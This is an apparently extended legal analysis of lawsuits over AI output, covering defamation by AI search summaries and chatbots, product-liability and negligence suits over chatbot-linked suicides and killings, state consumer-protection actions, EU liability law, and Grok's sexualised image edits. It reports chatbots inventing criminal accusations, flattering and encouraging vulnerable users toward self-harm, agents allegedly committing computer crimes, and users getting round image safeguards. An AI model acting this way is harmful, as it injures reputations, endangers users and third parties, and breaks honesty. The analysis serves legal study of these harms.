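Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer with about 200 employees, has a stronger case on almost every point where Walters's was weak. In late 2024, its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had searched on Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River. Google's AI Overview cited several pages for its claims about the lawsuit, but the company says none of them supported those claims. Some covered lawsuits against other solar companies.

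The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes Wolf River's account of a customer who called on 5 March 2025, worried about the supposed lawsuit. The chief executive told the customer that the report was false, but the customer still cancelled a contract worth $150,000. Wolf River sued that month and put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. By June it estimated total damages of $110 million to $210 million. These are the company's own figures, and it would have to separate the sales it lost because of the overview from those lost for other reasons. The single contract is much better evidence than the totals because the customer gave a reason for leaving.

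As a private company, Wolf River probably has to prove only negligence. It can also point to a precaution that the Munich judges thought Google could take, comparing summaries with their sources. Wolf River would still need evidence that this check was practical across an enormous number of searches and would have worked.

The case has mostly been about procedure. Google tried to move it to federal court, where large companies often prefer to defend themselves. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline, which began when it received the letter claiming $24.7 million. No court appears to have ruled on the defamation claim itself by early December.

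### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist known for campaigning against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 outputs from Google's AI products between 14 August and 17 October that year. Some accused him of sexual assault, including the rape of a minor. Others placed him at the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol or described him shooting a man in the leg. According to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, Google's spokesman said that the complaints mostly concerned errors by its earlier chatbot, Bard, and that Google had addressed those errors in 2023. Starbuck did complain about Bard, but all 22 outputs he is suing over are from 2025.

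On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). She did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for this motion that it can. The motion did not rely on Section 230 either. Delaware's pleading standard is also lower than the federal one, since a claim survives if success is reasonably conceivable, even if it isn't plausible.

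Google objected that Starbuck had not identified who received the outputs. Starbuck cited the chatbot's own statement that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he was asking the court to believe that the AI constantly lied about him, except when it helped his case. Adams accepted the allegation for now, since rejecting it would have meant drawing an inference in Google's favour. Starbuck also described, but did not name, two people who approached him after reading false claims.

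The same difficulty arises with Starbuck's most unusual theory. He alleges that the chatbot admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. If this is true, Google was far more than reckless. Google suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the statement, but Adams replied that she could not assume so before discovery. She reasoned that the AI might have examined its own design, found that Google built it to defame people like Starbuck, and reported this accurately. She called the theory "sensational" but would not discard it.

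The ruling is a defensible application of Delaware's rules, but the confession is very weak evidence. A model doesn't normally have access to its developer's reasons for training it a certain way, or to a count of its outputs to other users, but it can still produce a confident account of both when a user asks. Internal emails, training records and server logs would be much better evidence, and Starbuck can now request them.

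Starbuck's warnings to Google are a more conventional way to show actual malice. In December 2023 he complained publicly on X, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. Two months later she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. His letters of 31 July and 12 August 2025 reached Google's legal department before any of the 22 outputs. Google argued that Starbuck had not disclosed the letters' contents and that he had sent them to lawyers, not to the engineers responsible for the AI. Adams held that discovery could reveal their contents and who saw them. She would not assume that the legal department had no part in policing the outputs, especially since running such a system is a team effort.

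On damages, Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not presume harm. Adams found that Starbuck's account of emotional distress, including fear of an attack on his family, was enough under either state's law.

### Do disclaimers work?

AI companies warn users that their products make mistakes. When sued over false statements, they argue that a reasonable reader who saw the warning would not take the output as fact, and that the warning shows the company was being careful. Cason accepted both arguments in *Walters*. Goldman observes that if disclaimers are enough, no more lawsuits of this kind will succeed.

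Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story by saying it may not be true. The comparison did not help Walters, because Riehl had good reasons to doubt the story. It fits the situation of Wolf River's customers much better. They were searching for a company they were about to pay, not testing an AI product. The answer appeared above the usual results with Google's name on it and a list of sources, and the customers had no inside knowledge to check it against.

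Customers also didn't need to be certain that the accusation was true. Someone choosing a solar installer can hire another one, so even a moderate chance that it is true may be enough to lose the sale. The customer with the $150,000 contract left even after the chief executive had denied the story, and that denial was a far more specific warning than any general notice about AI mistakes. In a post on Reason's *Large Libel Models* page, which collects his writing on these cases, Volokh writes that a statement can defame someone even if readers know there is a considerable risk of error. He also quotes a warning that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust the models.

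Experienced readers can be misled as well. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes thinking he had missed something major while finishing an investigation for ProPublica. He had actually found a fictional website for a real company and received unreliable answers from Google. Most people looking for a contractor will not spend as long checking as Elliott, who investigates such things for a living.

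Google's position has some merit. Courts read words in context, and if warnings had no legal value, companies would have less reason to give them. But a warning that appears on every answer does not help readers tell which answers are false. A note saying that none of the cited pages confirms the accusation would be much more useful and would deserve more weight in court.

Since *Walters*, judges have been reluctant to rule on the effect of disclaimers early in a case. Adams did not know which warnings Google had shown to whom, and she noted that Delaware law does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that Google told a federal judge in Illinois that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers. The plaintiff in that case, James Keene, says he is a former FBI operative, and his story became a television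 series. He says Google described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the judge let part of the case proceed in September and treated whether a disclaimer had appeared as a disputed fact. The Munich court that ruled on AI Overviews rejected a similar argument from Google.

### Notice and correction

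Volokh's article *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output* proposes "notice and blocking" to address the problem that AI output has no human author. The injured person tells the company which false statement its model is producing and why it is false. The company then has a reasonable opportunity to investigate and block the statement. If it does nothing and the model repeats the statement, a court can treat the company as knowing that the statement is false. This supplies the human knowledge that actual malice requires, without making the company pay for an error that nobody there could have predicted.

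The proposal does little for people who learn about the falsehood only after it has harmed them. Conversations with chatbots are private, and Wolf River discovered the problem only after customers had left. The company would have to rely on negligence for those earlier losses. People will also send notices about true statements. A man with a real fraud conviction may claim that the model invented it, and a company worried about a lawsuit may find it cheaper to suppress the answer than to check the court records. Requiring evidence with each complaint would reduce this risk, although it is hard to document that something never happened.

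A false accusation is harder to correct in a model than on a newspaper's website because there is usually no stored sentence to delete. The wording varies, and the same question may produce the accusation one day and not the next. An engineer who tests a correction with ten questions therefore cannot be sure that it will work for other questions.

The bluntest solution is to block a person's name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answers before writing certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had complained about a false claim that he went to prison for bribery. Such a filter blocks the falsehood along with every true statement about the person and anyone who shares the name. For a business like Wolf River, disappearing from answers about local installers could also be costly.

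A narrower filter would block only answers that connect the person with the alleged crime. It would have to recognise paraphrases, translations and hints, yet let through the sentence "he was never in prison." Fine-tuning changes the model itself, but the correction may not carry over to differently worded questions, and it can affect answers about other subjects. For products that summarise web pages, checking accusations against the cited sources is the most promising option. This would catch an invented lawsuit, but not a false report that the model copied faithfully from a website.

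These difficulties are a good reason to require prompt and reasonable steps after a notice, rather than a guarantee that the statement will never return. They also make it important to decide which later statements a notice covers. Keene says that he first complained in May 2025 and that Google privately apologised for an unknown error. According to his amended complaint, an AI Overview again stated in June 2026 that he was serving a life sentence, and another in September called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin." His notice is strong evidence that Google knew about the life-sentence claim, because he had already complained about it. It is weaker evidence for the kingpin claim, unless he can show that Google knew its system kept inventing crimes for him and left it running.

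## Chatbots as defective products

Families suing AI companies over suicides and killings mostly argue that the company built a dangerous product, and they use the chat logs to show how that product affected the person who died. A defamation case instead depends on what a sentence means and what the company knew about it.

### Why plaintiffs attack the design

A claim about a chatbot's words faces obstacles that a claim about its design can partly avoid. Section 230 probably does not protect most generated answers, but a family suing over missing age checks depends less on winning that argument. Companies also say that the First Amendment protects chatbot output, and American courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In her *Order* (2025) in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida cited two cases in which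 courts declined to apply strict liability. In one, a mother said a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the other concerned the literature of Dungeons & Dragons.

Design decisions also make better evidence than individual answers. A chatbot may never repeat a particular answer, but a decision to train a model to be agreeable affects every user and is usually documented in emails and test results. If an engineer proposed a safeguard and a manager rejected it, jurors can understand that without knowing how a language model works.

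The weakness of this strategy is that a chatbot, unlike a car with faulty brakes, can hurt its user only through what it writes. A family suing over a chatbot has to explain how a feature led to the harmful conversation, and a judge may decide that the family is really objecting to the conversation itself.

### *Garcia* and the definition of a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, so companies say that they provide a service. Florida's courts follow the Restatement, a summary of American law that judges often adopt, and the version they use gives only tangible examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. A later version adds that intangible things like electricity count when people distribute and use them much like tangible goods. Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, relied on this history to argue that its chatbot was software and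 not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

The app lets users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, in February 2024. She alleges that Sewell, who was 14, downloaded the app in April 2023, when the app stores rated it suitable for children of 12. According to her, he talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, fell in love with one of them and became withdrawn, then killed himself moments after the character had urged him to "come home." She also alleges that Google had employed the founders and later licensed their model.

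Conway noted that courts disagree about whether online platforms are products. She was more persuaded by a Florida case about Lyft, in which a man hit by a car claimed that the ride-hailing app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app and not any idea it conveyed. Garcia objected to some of the characters' words, but she also complained that the app did not check ages, gave characters human mannerisms such as stuttering, offered no way to report problems and did not let users exclude indecent content. Conway held that Character.AI was a product as far as the claims arose from defects like these, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech.

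Her distinction works well for age checks, which someone can judge without reading any conversations. Her explanation is less convincing. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but a harmful book is also possible only because a publisher printed it. By that reasoning, almost any complaint about content could become a complaint about design.

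The hardest feature to classify is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. It appears only in words, but a sycophantic model will agree with opposite opinions from two different people, so its sycophancy is not an idea in the way a video game's plot is. A developer can also measure the tendency and train a model to show less of it, as with any other engineering fault. Sycophancy therefore seems closer to design, if the plaintiff objects to the model's tendency to agree and not to a particular opinion.

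Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and kept Google in the case because of its alleged involvement in the model. The case settled before an appeals court could review the product ruling. Eric Goldman warned in a post on his blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that early victories like this ruling might give plaintiffs false hope.

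If judges elsewhere decide that chatbots are services, families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove carelessness. Some plaintiffs prefer the service theory. Epstein Becker Green describes a March 2026 suit in which the insurer Nippon Life treats OpenAI as the provider of a professional service, because a person without a lawyer allegedly used ChatGPT to conduct a case against the insurer. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) finds that courts increasingly ask whether the alleged defect resembles the defaults, warnings and safeguards that product law already covers. Even a company that wins may first have to hand over its internal safety tests.

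### What makes a design defective

A design defect is present in every copy of a product, unlike a bad weld in one car. American courts use two main tests for it, and some states allow both.

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. A parent who gives a child a homework tool does not expect it to discuss methods of suicide. The test helps families who sue because it requires little technical evidence. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited it to products whose safety ordinary people can judge from experience. OpenAI could argue that consumers have no settled expectations about how a language model should handle a six-hour conversation.

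The risk-utility test weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits, considering whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. Many states require the plaintiff to identify that safer design. In California, however, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) examines a California suit by the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23. They plead both tests and say that safer alternatives were available.

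A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger that it knew or should have known about and that users would not recognise. The plaintiff has to show that a warning would have made a difference. In Florida the claim fails if the person ignored existing warnings or already understood the risk. Character Technologies objected that Garcia had not said whether she usually read warnings or monitored her son's devices. Conway ruled that it was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept him off the app if she had known of the danger.

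Negligence asks about the company's conduct instead of the product. Judge Learned Hand gave the standard formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard to look after it. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. When a precaution would only reduce a risk, P should be the reduction it brings.

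In an example with invented numbers, a service with 20 million teenage users could add a safeguard that stops a conversation after repeated signs of suicidal intent and connects the user to a human counsellor. The safeguard would lower each user's yearly chance of dying by suicide by one in five million, preventing four deaths a year. If a court valued each death at $10 million, P × L would be $40 million. Engineers and counsellors would cost $16 million a year. The system would also interrupt 300,000 conversations a year by mistake, such as those about essays on *Hamlet*. Valuing the user's lost time and annoyance at $30 per interruption would add $9 million. B would then be $25 million, which is less than P × L, so leaving the safeguard out would be negligent.

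Now suppose that the safeguard would prevent two deaths, not four. P × L falls to $20 million, so the company acted reasonably. The two sides could therefore agree on every cost and still reach opposite results if they disagreed about how well the safeguard works. Some users might also stop confiding in the chatbot if they expected it to interrupt them, and a few of them might come to harm as a result. Jurors rarely do this calculation, but it shows that the most important evidence is about the safeguard's effects, and usually only the company could have run the experiment to measure them.

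### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Tyson & Mendes, a law firm, describes the suit as apparently the first to test whether a general chatbot can be treated like a consumer product that injured someone. The parents' *First Amended Complaint* pleads both design defect and failure to warn under strict liability and again under negligence, so that the negligence claims could survive even if the court finds that ChatGPT is not a product.

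The parents say that ChatGPT encouraged their son, Adam, to kill himself and helped him plan his death, and they blame choices OpenAI made about GPT-4o, the model he used. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reports their claims that OpenAI made the model human-like and sycophantic and rushed it to market. They also say that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm.

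The copyright comparison, if accurate, is probably the parents' best evidence of a feasible alternative design. But a chatbot that abruptly refuses to talk to a suicidal teenager could leave him more alone, whereas refusing to reproduce song lyrics harms nobody. Since the system already flagged messages, a better alternative might be for it to alert a parent or bring in a human when it does so.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents had quoted selected parts of the chats, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis services or people he trusted more than 100 times. If the transcripts confirm this, the safeguards worked at least partly.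 The number also helps the parents, because the safeguards were arguably inadequate if ChatGPT recognised the danger that often and still continued the conversation.

OpenAI also blamed misuse. TechSpot reports that the company cited terms of service that forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm and tell them not to treat output as their only source of facts. This defence looks weak because misuse normally excuses a manufacturer only when it was unforeseeable, and a company that prohibits a use has foreseen it. The terms may also not block the claims, since a minor can usually cancel a contract and the parents are suing partly over their own loss.

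According to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the family's lawyers replied that OpenAI had changed its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour, so that ChatGPT would keep discussing self-harm. They added that OpenAI had not explained the last hours of Adam's life. No court has decided whose account is right.

### The coordinated California cases

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI from different California courts, including *Raine*, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP No. 5431. One judge manages the shared evidence and legal questions, but each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the eight cases described in the petition. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26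 and 48. Stronger age checks would not have helped the three adults, although teenagers get most of the attention.

The court assigned the cases to Judge Ethan Schulman, who appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. Microsoft is also a defendant. The proceeding had grown to 33 cases by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

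One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father says that ChatGPT became a philosophy mentor to Mathias after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and that it later romanticized ancient suicides. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he had no history of mental illness. If the logs match the father's account, a keyword filter would have had difficulty detecting the danger, since a conversation about the Stoics can resemble schoolwork for a long time.

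OpenAI argues in its filings that ChatGPT is a "software based service," a phrase quoted in National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Schulman does not appear to have ruled on this by early December. His decision will not bind other states, but it would apply to far more plaintiffs than Conway's did, and a California appeals court could review it.

### Causation

Even a plainly defective chatbot may not have caused a particular death. A family has to show that the defect was a substantial factor in the death, and that the law should hold the company responsible despite the deceased person's own act.

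Courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act that broke the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. The main exceptions were for hospitals and jails, which control the person, and for defendants whose wrongdoing had caused the mental illness. Garcia's lawyers invoked the first exception, arguing that Character Technologies controlled the app. Conway found no authority for this, since a hospital's duty comes from its power to supervise and restrain a patient. She relied instead on a broader Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it has a duty to reduce it.

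Her approach is sensible when suicide is the danger the missing safeguard should have protected against. A company that builds a system to detect suicidal messages cannot easily say it never foresaw a suicide. But foreseeability answers only the legal objection, and does not establish that this person would have lived if the chatbot had been different.

OpenAI's main answer to the Raines concerns causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes its claim that Adam had shown "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm" for years before he used ChatGPT. This is partly answered by the rule that a defendant must take its victims as it finds them. Someone who carelessly injures a frail man is liable for the whole injury, even if a healthier man would have been unhurt. A vulnerable teenager's family can use the same rule, but only after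 proving that the chatbot helped cause the harm.

It is hard to prove from a chat log that a chatbot caused a suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations each week that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is more than a million people. Some of them would have died whatever the chatbot wrote, and their logs would still look terrible. Others probably lived because it persuaded them to call someone, but those conversations don't lead to lawsuits.

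The better evidence is a log that shows the chatbot pushing the user in a direction he was not already going. For example, he may have been well before the conversations, the chatbot may have raised the subject first, or it may have talked him out of telling his mother. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a plaintiff with existing bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions. He survived, so he can at least testify about what he believed before and after. Experts might also replay a conversation with a safer model to see where it would have gone differently, though a simulated user is a poor substitute for the real one.

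### Harm to other people and the duty to warn

When a user kills someone else, another deliberate act comes between the design and the injury. Ramakrishnan's example of the deluded son comes from a lawsuit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, her estate sued in state court and his sued in federal court, where OpenAI has so far failed to end the case. Both estates say that ChatGPT confirmed his delusions. Because Soelberg is both an alleged victim of the product and his mother's killer, a jury might divide the blame and award the two estates very different amounts.

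These are still design claims. They do not require anyone at OpenAI to have known about Soelberg, because a model that endorses delusions is dangerous to the people around its users in general. But a claim that the company should have warned someone depends on what it knew about a particular person.

American law normally imposes no duty to warn others about a dangerous person. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that the therapist's relationship with the patient created a duty to take reasonable care to protect her. States have since adopted different versions of the rule. A chatbot company may hold an equally explicit confession from a user, though it is not a therapist.

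In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. If no employee had seen the conversations and their content was ambiguous, this is a good answer to a claim about warning, but a much less complete one to the claim that the product encouraged him.

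In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 over violent content, and employees had considered telling the police. The company decided that the activity did not show a credible and imminent threat, and it contacted the police only after the attack. It later told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under its revised rules. Victims' families have sued. Because OpenAI had already looked at her conversations, the families do not need to argue that it should read everyone's. They do have to show that the police would have been able to prevent an attack eight months later.

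A general duty to report suspicious users would have serious drawbacks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack, and that a detector finds all 10 and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the others. The police would receive about 10,010 reports, all but 10 of them about innocent people, including novelists and teenagers making bad jokes. Police visits can be dangerous, especially for people in a mental health crisis.

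A narrower duty is easier to defend. It could begin when a trained employee has reviewed an account and concluded that the user is seriously planning violence. This would cover an account like the Tumbler Ridge one if its reviewers reached that conclusion, but probably not the Florida account as OpenAI describes it. A company could avoid the duty by reviewing less, so lawmakers would have to combine it with a minimum standard for review.

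When a company has already been warned about a user, plaintiffs can also claim negligent entrustment, the rule that makes someone liable for lending a car to a friend who is obviously drunk. A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe listed this claim first in her *Complaint* (2026), ahead of design defect and failure to warn. The theory fits hosted access well because the company can withdraw access at any time by closing the user's account.

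### The suits by state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a court of their own state. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states share lawyers and that their complaints share long passages of text. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite the age ratings of 12 and 13 that OpenAI claimed for its app, the company's largely abandoned non-profit status and its allegedly broken promise to devote more computing power to safety research.

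The harms alleged in the complaints include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents, after OpenAI admitted that some of its agents had done things that the states regard as computer crimes.

Consumer protection law lets the states avoid much of what makes the families' cases difficult. It covers services as well as goods, so the states don't have to prove that ChatGPT is a product. A state typically has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead consumers about something important to them. It can seek penalties and a change in the company's practices without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Private plaintiffs have a harder time under the same kind of law. Garcia sued under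 Florida's version, citing characters that insisted they were real people or presented themselves as licensed therapists, and she had to allege that the deception injured her son.

The states' difficulty is proving that OpenAI's statements were specific enough to be false. The word "trustworthy" may be only ordinary advertising, but an expert can test a claim that a parental control blocks certain content. The age ratings fall somewhere between the two. The case would be strongest if internal documents showed that employees warned of a danger while the company publicly denied it, and Bernard and Hendrix report that the states rely on several whistleblowers to show this.

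OpenAI replied that its protections for young users are better than those of many competitors and that no system is perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. The same report notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta in 2023. That litigation used a similar approach and won $942 million. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by contradicting a statement on OpenAI's page for parents. None of the nine states has yet proved its allegations.

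### The European directive and the AI LEAD Act

The European Union has settled by legislation the question Schulman still has to answer. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, defines software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or a company's servers, and its preamble explicitly mentions AI systems. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones, so the first judgments on chatbots under the new rules are probably years away.

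Liability is strict. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and courts must consider its foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and its ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer that still controls a product through updates remains responsible for defects that appear later. This rule suits hosted chatbots, which companies change constantly. Victims can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as for damaged property and private data. They cannot use the directive to claim for a ruined reputation or a purely financial loss, so it would not have helped the Munich publisher.

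The rules on evidence may matter as much as the definition. Many European countries have nothing like American discovery. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

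A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In a case like *Raine*, it could argue that the user's earlier illness explains the death. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although that would be hard to prove for sycophancy, which researchers have studied for years.

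The directive leaves some doubt about whether harmful words can make a product defective. According to its preamble, information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar conclusion in *Krone-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer would cite this case. The injured user would reply that the newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake, whereas the chatbot produced the mistake itself, so the software malfunctioned. The user's argument seems better, but no European court has decided the point under the new directive.

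In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped people obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and would sometimes have presumed that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. It could have covered discrimination and other losses outside product liability. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with fault-based claims depend on national law, which varies between countries.

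US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises or an unreasonably dangerous product. A company that deploys someone else's system could be held liable as a developer if it substantially changed or intentionally misused the system. The bill would also restrict the use of contract terms to escape liability, which would make it harder for OpenAI to rely on its terms of service. States could keep stricter rules.

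Under the bill, families would not have to argue that a chatbot is a product rather than a service. They would still have to prove causation, without presumptions as generous as the European ones, though American discovery partly makes up for their absence. Like the proposals to repeal Section 230, the bill will lapse at the end of the current Congress unless it passes before then.

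## Who answers for sexualised images: the user or the company

In most of the chatbot cases, the user is a victim. But a user who asks an image generator to undress a woman he knows is the wrongdoer, and she may never have used the product. The company can blame him because he plainly meant to do harm. The biggest test of that defence so far concerns Grok, the chatbot and image generator that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network, X.

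### What happened on X

In late 2025, X added Grok's image-editing tools to its social network. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a stranger could take a photo from someone else's post, have Grok turn it into a sexualised picture and share it on X. Users did this to women and, in some cases, to children, often asking for bikinis. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), Musk had Grok put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and replied "perfect." After the press reported that children were among the victims, he wrote that people who used Grok this way would "suffer consequences."

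There are two main estimates of the scale. The New York Times (2026) examined 4.4 million images that Grok posted over nine days and conservatively judged that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images over the 11 days from 29 December and estimated that 65% of the total, about 3 million, were sexualised images of women, men or children.

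The Center's figure is higher partly because it counted more kinds of people. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that the Center's definition included photorealistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not look at the original photos or the prompts and did not determine consent. Some of the people may have requested the pictures of themselves. Grok seems to have produced roughly two to three million sexualised images in under two weeks, but nobody knows how many were made against the subject's wishes.

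The Center also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. This estimate is based on only about 100 images in its sample, so chance alone could move it by about 20% in either direction, and judging a person's age from a picture adds more uncertainty. An estimate 20% lower would still be very large, at about 18,000 images.

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026, and The Independent reports that it added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. The North Carolina Department of Justice said later that month that the changes appeared to have reduced the number of sexualised images. The paywall was a poor safeguard by itself, because paying users could still request the same edits. The technical restrictions matter more for the lawsuits, because if xAI could add them within about two weeks of the flood of images, it could probably have added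 them before launch.

### Blaming the user

The user picks the victim, supplies her photo and writes the prompt, and nobody at xAI knows who she is. He also acts on purpose, and the law generally treats deliberate harm as worse than careless harm. His request breaks xAI's terms, which prohibit "undressing or nudifying real persons." When Virginia and Oregon sued in November, X's safety team replied that users had deliberately got around its safeguards.

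Pursuing users can also work. xAI says in a July court filing that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which led to at least 244 arrests. These figures support its claim that it takes abuse seriously, but they also show how much of the abuse it can detect.

The company may still be at fault. The defence that users evaded safeguards depends on how good the safeguards were, and the North Carolina department says that users could make and post the images "at the click of a button." If so, many users had little to evade. The terms of service are a contract between xAI and the user, so they cannot take away the rights of a woman who never agreed to them. Like OpenAI's ban on asking about self-harm, the terms also suggest that the company foresaw the misuse.

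Users are also difficult to sue. Many are anonymous, live abroad or have no money, and the victim has to find each of them separately. xAI could block requests for these images from all users.

### Blaming the company

When a user describes a picture to Grok, software on xAI's servers makes it, so the company has a chance to refuse each request. People who defend image generators often compare them to Photoshop, whose maker does not usually pay damages when someone fakes a nude with it, but a Photoshop user does the editing himself. A closer comparison might be an artist who draws fake nudes to order. Few people would excuse the artist just because the customer chose the subject. The comparison is imperfect because the artist, unlike xAI's staff, sees every picture.

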